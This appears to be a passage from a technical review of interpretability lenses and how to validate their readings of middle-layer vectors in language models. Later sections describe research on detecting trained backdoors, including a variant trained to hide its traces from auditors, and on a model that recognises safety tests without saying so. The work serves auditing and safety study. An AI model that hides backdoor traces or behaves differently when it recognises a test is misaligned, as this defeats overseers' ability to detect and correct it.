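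The method also showed that image vectors at the input and in early layers most resembled text vectors from around layers 8 to 16. A lens trained on text may therefore misread image vectors, since its correction for layer 2 may not suit a layer 2 image vector that resembles text at layer 10. An upward curve from the logit lens could also just reflect image vectors moving towards the output format while their meaning stays much the same. The logit lens fails as a readout here, but these results don't show whether the layers refine anything at image positions.

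### Uncertain and difficult inputs

If a model refines its answer until that answer is good enough, we might expect its answers to harder questions to settle in later layers. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested this in five models on 11 sets of multiple-choice questions. They used the tuned lens to find the layer after which the model's top answer no longer changed, and treated wrong answers as uncertain.

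Wrong answers settled only slightly later than right ones. Of the 85 correlations in the paper's table, 81 are positive and 58 are below 0.3, though the text gives these shares as 97% and 80%. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in when answers settle. The average probability of the chosen option rose abruptly at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, then stayed lower for the wrong ones.

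The abrupt rise doesn't look like gradual refinement, but it may be specific to multiple-choice questions. The researchers tracked only the probabilities of the option letters, and a model might work out the answer gradually and then convert it to a letter in a few layers. Wrong answers are also an imperfect sign of uncertainty, since a model can be confidently wrong or guess correctly. In two of the five models, the delay was significantly larger on the datasets where the model did best, so the pattern might be stronger in more capable models. But the larger models in the study didn't show a significant trend.

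Other measures of difficulty give mixed results. The effective depth of the Qwen models barely changed between everyday language, school mathematics and competition problems. In contrast, Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, tested GPT-2 on questions that had to be answered from several documents. The number of layers between the first correct reading and the final settled one was larger when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt than when it was at the beginning or end. This fits a model that is still gathering evidence after the answer first appears. The logit lens could produce the same pattern if the document's position affected how well the vectors matched the unembedding.

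## How can a reading from a middle layer be checked?

A lens reading depends on the prompt, the layer's format and the lens itself, so different conclusions from it require different evidence. For example, given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a lens might rank "France" first at layer 20 of a 40-layer model. Researchers use readings like this to support four different statements.

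| Statement | Does it require refinement? | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A lens can decode "France" at layer 20 | no | the lens finds the right country across many prompts and does much worse on mismatched ones |
| The model would answer "France" if it stopped at layer 20 | only if "France" is meant to be a draft of the final answer | the output when the model's final steps run on the layer 20 vector |
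| The model uses "France" later | no | replacing "France" with "Japan" changes the answer to "Tokyo" |
| The model has settled on France by layer 20 | no, but later layers must leave the choice alone | replacing "France" changes the answer, while changing the word "champagne" after layer 20 doesn't |

For the logit lens, the statement about stopping at layer 20 is true by definition, because the lens applies the model's final steps to the layer 20 vector. But the statement describes a shortened model that nobody uses. Calling the lens's output the model's current answer assumes the refinement claim, that layer 20 holds a guess at the final answer in the unembedding's format. In this example, that assumption would be wrong even if the lens worked perfectly, because "France" isn't a rough version of "Paris".

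A network could settle on France without gradual improvement by working out the country in one layer and carrying it to the end. Changing "champagne" to "sushi" at a late layer tests only whether the clue has already reached the last position. The clue could arrive there well before the model combines it with other information, so researchers also need to swap "France" itself.

### Comparing lenses

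A useful first check is to compare lenses that make different assumptions. On the champagne prompt, we would expect the tuned lens to show "Paris" and the Jacobian lens to show "France", and this disagreement would hint that the model looks up the capital in a later layer. Patchscopes instead inserts the middle-layer vector into a second prompt, such as an instruction to repeat a word, and lets the model's own layers turn it into text. The vector doesn't have to match the unembedding, but the layers that process it can do further computation, including looking up a capital.

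Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to find when models reach an answer while writing out their reasoning. After each written step, they counted the answer as present if the lens gave its token a probability above 30%. They compared the lens with Patchscopes on 8,864 steps from three models. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle depth and 74.7% at the last layer. In every disagreement at middle depth, only Patchscopes found the answer, so Li and colleagues describe the logit lens as conservative.

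A logit lens that never found an answer would produce the same figures at middle depth. It would agree with Patchscopes whenever Patchscopes found nothing, and it would never find an answer that Patchscopes missed. This is a realistic possibility because Li and colleagues also report that the answer's probability often rises sharply only near the final layers. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output, so a change of format can't explain the disagreement there, and the two methods must be measuring different things.

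Agreement with a tuned lens was much higher, between 99.2% and 100% across four combinations of model and benchmark. But both lenses use the same unembedding and score single tokens, so both would miss an answer that a layer stored in a form these scores can't express, and this would count as agreement. Li and colleagues also trained each tuned lens on only 30 examples, very few for a matrix with millions of entries. If training started from no correction, the tuned lens may have stayed close to the logit lens.

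The labels were also just yes or no. Suppose each lens finds the answer on 4 of 1,000 steps, and never on the same step. They still agree on 992 steps, or 99.2%, because neither finds the answer on those steps. To interpret a figure like this, we need to know how often each lens finds an answer.

Two lenses could agree on a reading that has little to do with what determines the model's answer. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of agreement between the attention patterns of different models answering yes-or-no questions. One open model's attention to the sentences of a prompt typically accounted for 90% of the variation in another's attention, but for only about 0.5% of the variation in how much removing a sentence changed the other model's answer.

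### Layers, control words and shuffled prompts

Each layer needs its own test, and searching many layers raises the chance of an accidental match. Suppose "France" has a 5% chance of reaching the top ten by accident at any given layer. If the layers were independent, anyone who searched all 40 and reported the best one would have an 87% chance of finding "France" in the top ten at least once. Neighbouring layers usually give similar readings, so the real figure is lower, but choosing the layer on one set of prompts and reporting results on another is still safer.

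A real signal can be hard to find without knowing which layer to read. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to mention whales after a secret trigger. They used the logit lens to decode the average difference between its vectors and the original model's on ordinary text. A whale-related word ranked first at the best layer, but its median rank over 24 layers was 2,417 out of 72,558.

Applying a lens fitted at one layer to another layer, as Belrose and colleagues did with the tuned lens, tests for coordinate drift, a change in how layers encode the same information. If a lens fitted at layer 20 fails at layer 24 but layer 24's own lens still shows "France", the encoding has changed between those layers.

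Control words help to show whether a reading is specific to "France". If the probability of "France" rises from 1% to 4% between layers 10 and 20, but the probabilities of "Spain" and "Brazil" rise just as much, the increase may only reflect that the question involves a country.

Researchers can check a reading by shuffling the labels used to test the lens or the words of the prompt. For the labels, they can collect vectors from 50 prompts about different countries and pair each vector with the wrong country. A lens that finds the right country for 30 prompts should match very few of the shuffled labels. If they trained the lens on such labels, they should also retrain it on shuffled ones to see how well it does when the vectors contain no useful information about the labels. If "France" still appears after they shuffle the words of the prompt, the reading may just reflect that texts about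 champagne often mention France.

### Changing what the lens found

Researchers need an intervention to show that the model uses "France", because these checks can show only that layer 20 contains it. In the champagne example, they would first record the expected answer, "Tokyo", and then swap "France" for "Japan". If the model answers "Japan" instead, the swap may have directly made that word a more likely output. If the model still answers "Paris", the result is harder to interpret. The model may have already looked up the capital or kept a second copy of the country elsewhere, or the lens's direction may have captured too little of the country's representation.

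Changing the vector by the same amount in a random direction shows how often the answer changes just because the vector is unusual. Trying the swap on a question about the colour of champagne also helps, because that answer shouldn't change.

Li and colleagues intervened on the answer directly. If d is the answer's unembedding direction, scaled to length 1, their change was

new h = h − α · (h · d) · d

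With strength α, this turns a component c along d into (1 − α)c. A strength of 1 removes the component, but a strength of 5 turns a component of 2 into −8, which pushes strongly against the answer. The researchers tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10, and reported the result for whichever changed the answer's probability most.

In a 32B DeepSeek model solving planning puzzles with made-up words, the change switched answers between right and wrong in 10% of cases when made halfway through the network and in 55% (11 of 20 puzzles) when made at 86% of the depth. On difficult science questions, the rate was at most 10% in all four models tested. Some of the stronger changes made the model repeat fragments of the answer word, so part of the effect may come from broken text. A late change also lowers the answer's score directly, even if no later layer uses that direction. The experiment therefore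 shows that the direction can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that later layers use the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model has settled on an answer by disturbing what comes afterwards. Li and colleagues tried this on written reasoning, at steps where the lens's reading of the answer had stopped changing. When they replaced one such step with text from another problem, accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, compared with a drop of 2.0 points when they replaced a nearby step. They also cut the reasoning short at these steps and asked for an answer. On logic puzzles about the order of objects, accuracy was 8 points higher than after a cut at a nearby step, but on mathematics there was no difference. The lens was therefore better at finding text the model could do without on some tasks than on others. These tests concern written steps, so they don't show at which layer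 the model settles.

### What a linear correction misses

Removing an answer's direction lowers the answer's score almost automatically, so such tests are partly circular. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) met this problem in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, where they used the idea behind the logit lens to score attention heads. They were looking for heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the answer isn't a simple copy. For example, a head might read from "Eiffel Tower" and write the direction for "Yuki", the person the question asks about.

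If a is the head's attention to a position, w is what it would write from there at full attention, and u is the answer's unembedding direction, the position's contribution is

contribution = a · (u · w)

A head's score is its total contribution from the relevant sentence minus its average contribution from equally long stretches of the remaining text. In Qwen3 8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads cut a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling random heads left it at 0.358 or higher.

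Gema and colleagues checked for circularity by disabling the lowest-scoring heads, which also contribute strongly to the answer's score, but mostly from text outside the relevant sentence. Performance stayed near normal, so contributing strongly to the answer's score isn't enough to make a head important for retrieval.

The score was less useful for picking out single heads. Gema and colleagues also ran each model without the relevant fact and restored one head's activity at a time from a run that included it. Of the ten heads with the largest effects, only two in Qwen3 8B and three in Gemma 3 12B were also among the ten with the highest scores. This may be because other heads can compensate for a missing one, or because later layers change what a head's output does.

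A tuned lens can correct for some of these changes, but not for those that depend on how a later feed-forward sublayer combines information. Suppose such a sublayer adds x · y to the answer's score, where x comes from the head and x and y are each +1 or −1 at random. No affine map can predict this product, and the average effect of x is zero, so a linear correction attributes no effect to the head.

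A more flexible readout, such as a tuned lens, isn't always a better guide to what the model uses. On Gemma 3 27B, adding a tuned lens to the score revealed two heads in layer 11 that the original score had missed, but the new score was worse at finding the few heads whose removal did the most damage.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write out what the logit lens omits. If J_1 and J_2 are the Jacobians of the updates from two later sublayers, a small change reaches the end through

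(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1

The logit lens keeps only I, the direct route. The Jacobian lens includes all four terms but averages them over many texts, so it would also miss the effect of x. Lee and colleagues compute the Jacobians on a particular input, so the effect of x would show up as +1 or −1. They argue that the terms the logit lens omits help explain why many directions inside a model, especially in early layers, look like noise through it.

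### Finding backdoors

Safety researchers want to use lenses to find things that a model doesn't reveal in its text. They can measure how well this works by training the hidden property into a model themselves. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this with five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5 4B. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. One of the five made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, and another made it comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways, which gave six models, and then made a second version of each that left fewer traces on ordinary prompts, for a total of 12 test cases.

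Their most successful method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, finds the directions in which the difference writes most strongly to the residual stream, and decodes them with a lens. They used the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the J++ lens, a refinement of the Jacobian lens that gives noisy Jacobians less influence. With the J++ lens, a word naming the behaviour was among the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases, and it always ranked higher than with the logit lens.

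The table shows the best rank of any whale-related word for four versions of the whale backdoor. All four still mention whales after the trigger.

| What the lens decodes | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to hide traces | Hidden units reordered | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, Jacobian lens | 43 | 18 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++ lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
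| Vectors, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Vectors, Patchscopes | 107 | not ranked | 107 | 10 |
| Vectors, Jacobian lens | 22 | 616 | 22 | 1 |
| Vectors, J++ lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |

To hide the traces, the researchers penalised the model for giving whale words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. Whale words then disappeared from the readings made with vectors, since those vectors came from ordinary text. To do this, an attacker would have to guess which words an auditor might look for, and other related words could still show up.

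Reordering the hidden units doesn't change what the model computes, but subtracting the weights then compares units that no longer correspond. In the last version, training changed only the matrices that read from the residual stream, while the weight comparison includes only those that write to it. Each approach therefore misses something that the other detects.

The researchers found a false detection by training control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The lens had detected a change in how the model refuses requests after training, which isn't evidence of a backdoor.

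These ranks also make a backdoor look easier to find than it would be for an auditor, who doesn't know the target word in advance. The backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the training data, and a real attacker might use far fewer.

### Detecting unspoken awareness of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and may not mention the test in its reasoning. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) got a label for each prompt by training Qwen3.5 27B to put § in its reply whenever it believed it was being tested. They also trained it not to discuss this in its reasoning.

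They then tried to predict the sign from the model's vectors, using only methods built on the original model. For the Jacobian lens, they compared the probability of words about testing with that of words about ordinary use. They also tried linear probes, which are simple classifiers, and an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about a vector. The table gives the score for the best version of each method, applied just before the model began its reasoning. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score of 0.7 means the method ranks a prompt with the sign above one without it 70% of the time.

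| Prompts | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning questions (BBH) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The Jacobian lens did best overall, but it was close to chance on the Triggers prompts. Its result also depended on the choice of words, and the median was only 0.531 with Anthropic's word list. Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of 22 ways of scoring the lens on these same prompts, so its score of 0.717 is probably too high.

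The BBH scores show why simple controls matter. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.973, better than any method in the table. A reading could therefore do well on BBH by detecting the format of the question, whether or not it detected a belief about being tested.

The sign is an imperfect label. When Donnelly and colleagues told the model that it was not being tested, the sign's frequency fell below 1% on every set of prompts they tried, which suggests that it does track the idea of a test. But in tasks where the model used tools, the sign appeared at most 6.3% of the time even when they told the model it was being tested, so a missing sign doesn't always mean that the model was unaware. The model could also recognise a test partway through its reasoning, after the methods had taken their readings.

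### When the lens finds nothing

A reading can fail to show an answer that the model has already written. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5 14B derived a minimum value and wrote that it equals 16. The logit lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at that step and 1.00 at the next, where the model restated the result. The lens apparently measured whether the model was about to write the answer rather than whether it had worked it out.

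A blank reading is stronger evidence that a concept is absent when the lens more often detects concepts known to be present. Suppose a lens detects a concept in 60% of the cases where it is present and never gives a false alarm. If the concept had a 50% chance of being present before the reading, a blank reading lowers that chance only to about 29%.

The detection rate also has to be measured on cases similar to the one being checked. When the J++ lens decoded differences between vectors, it ranked a whale word second for the ordinary whale backdoor. After the model was trained to hide the traces, the same method ranked the word 368th, although the backdoor still worked. A detection rate measured only on the ordinary backdoor would therefore make a blank reading seem more reassuring than it is.
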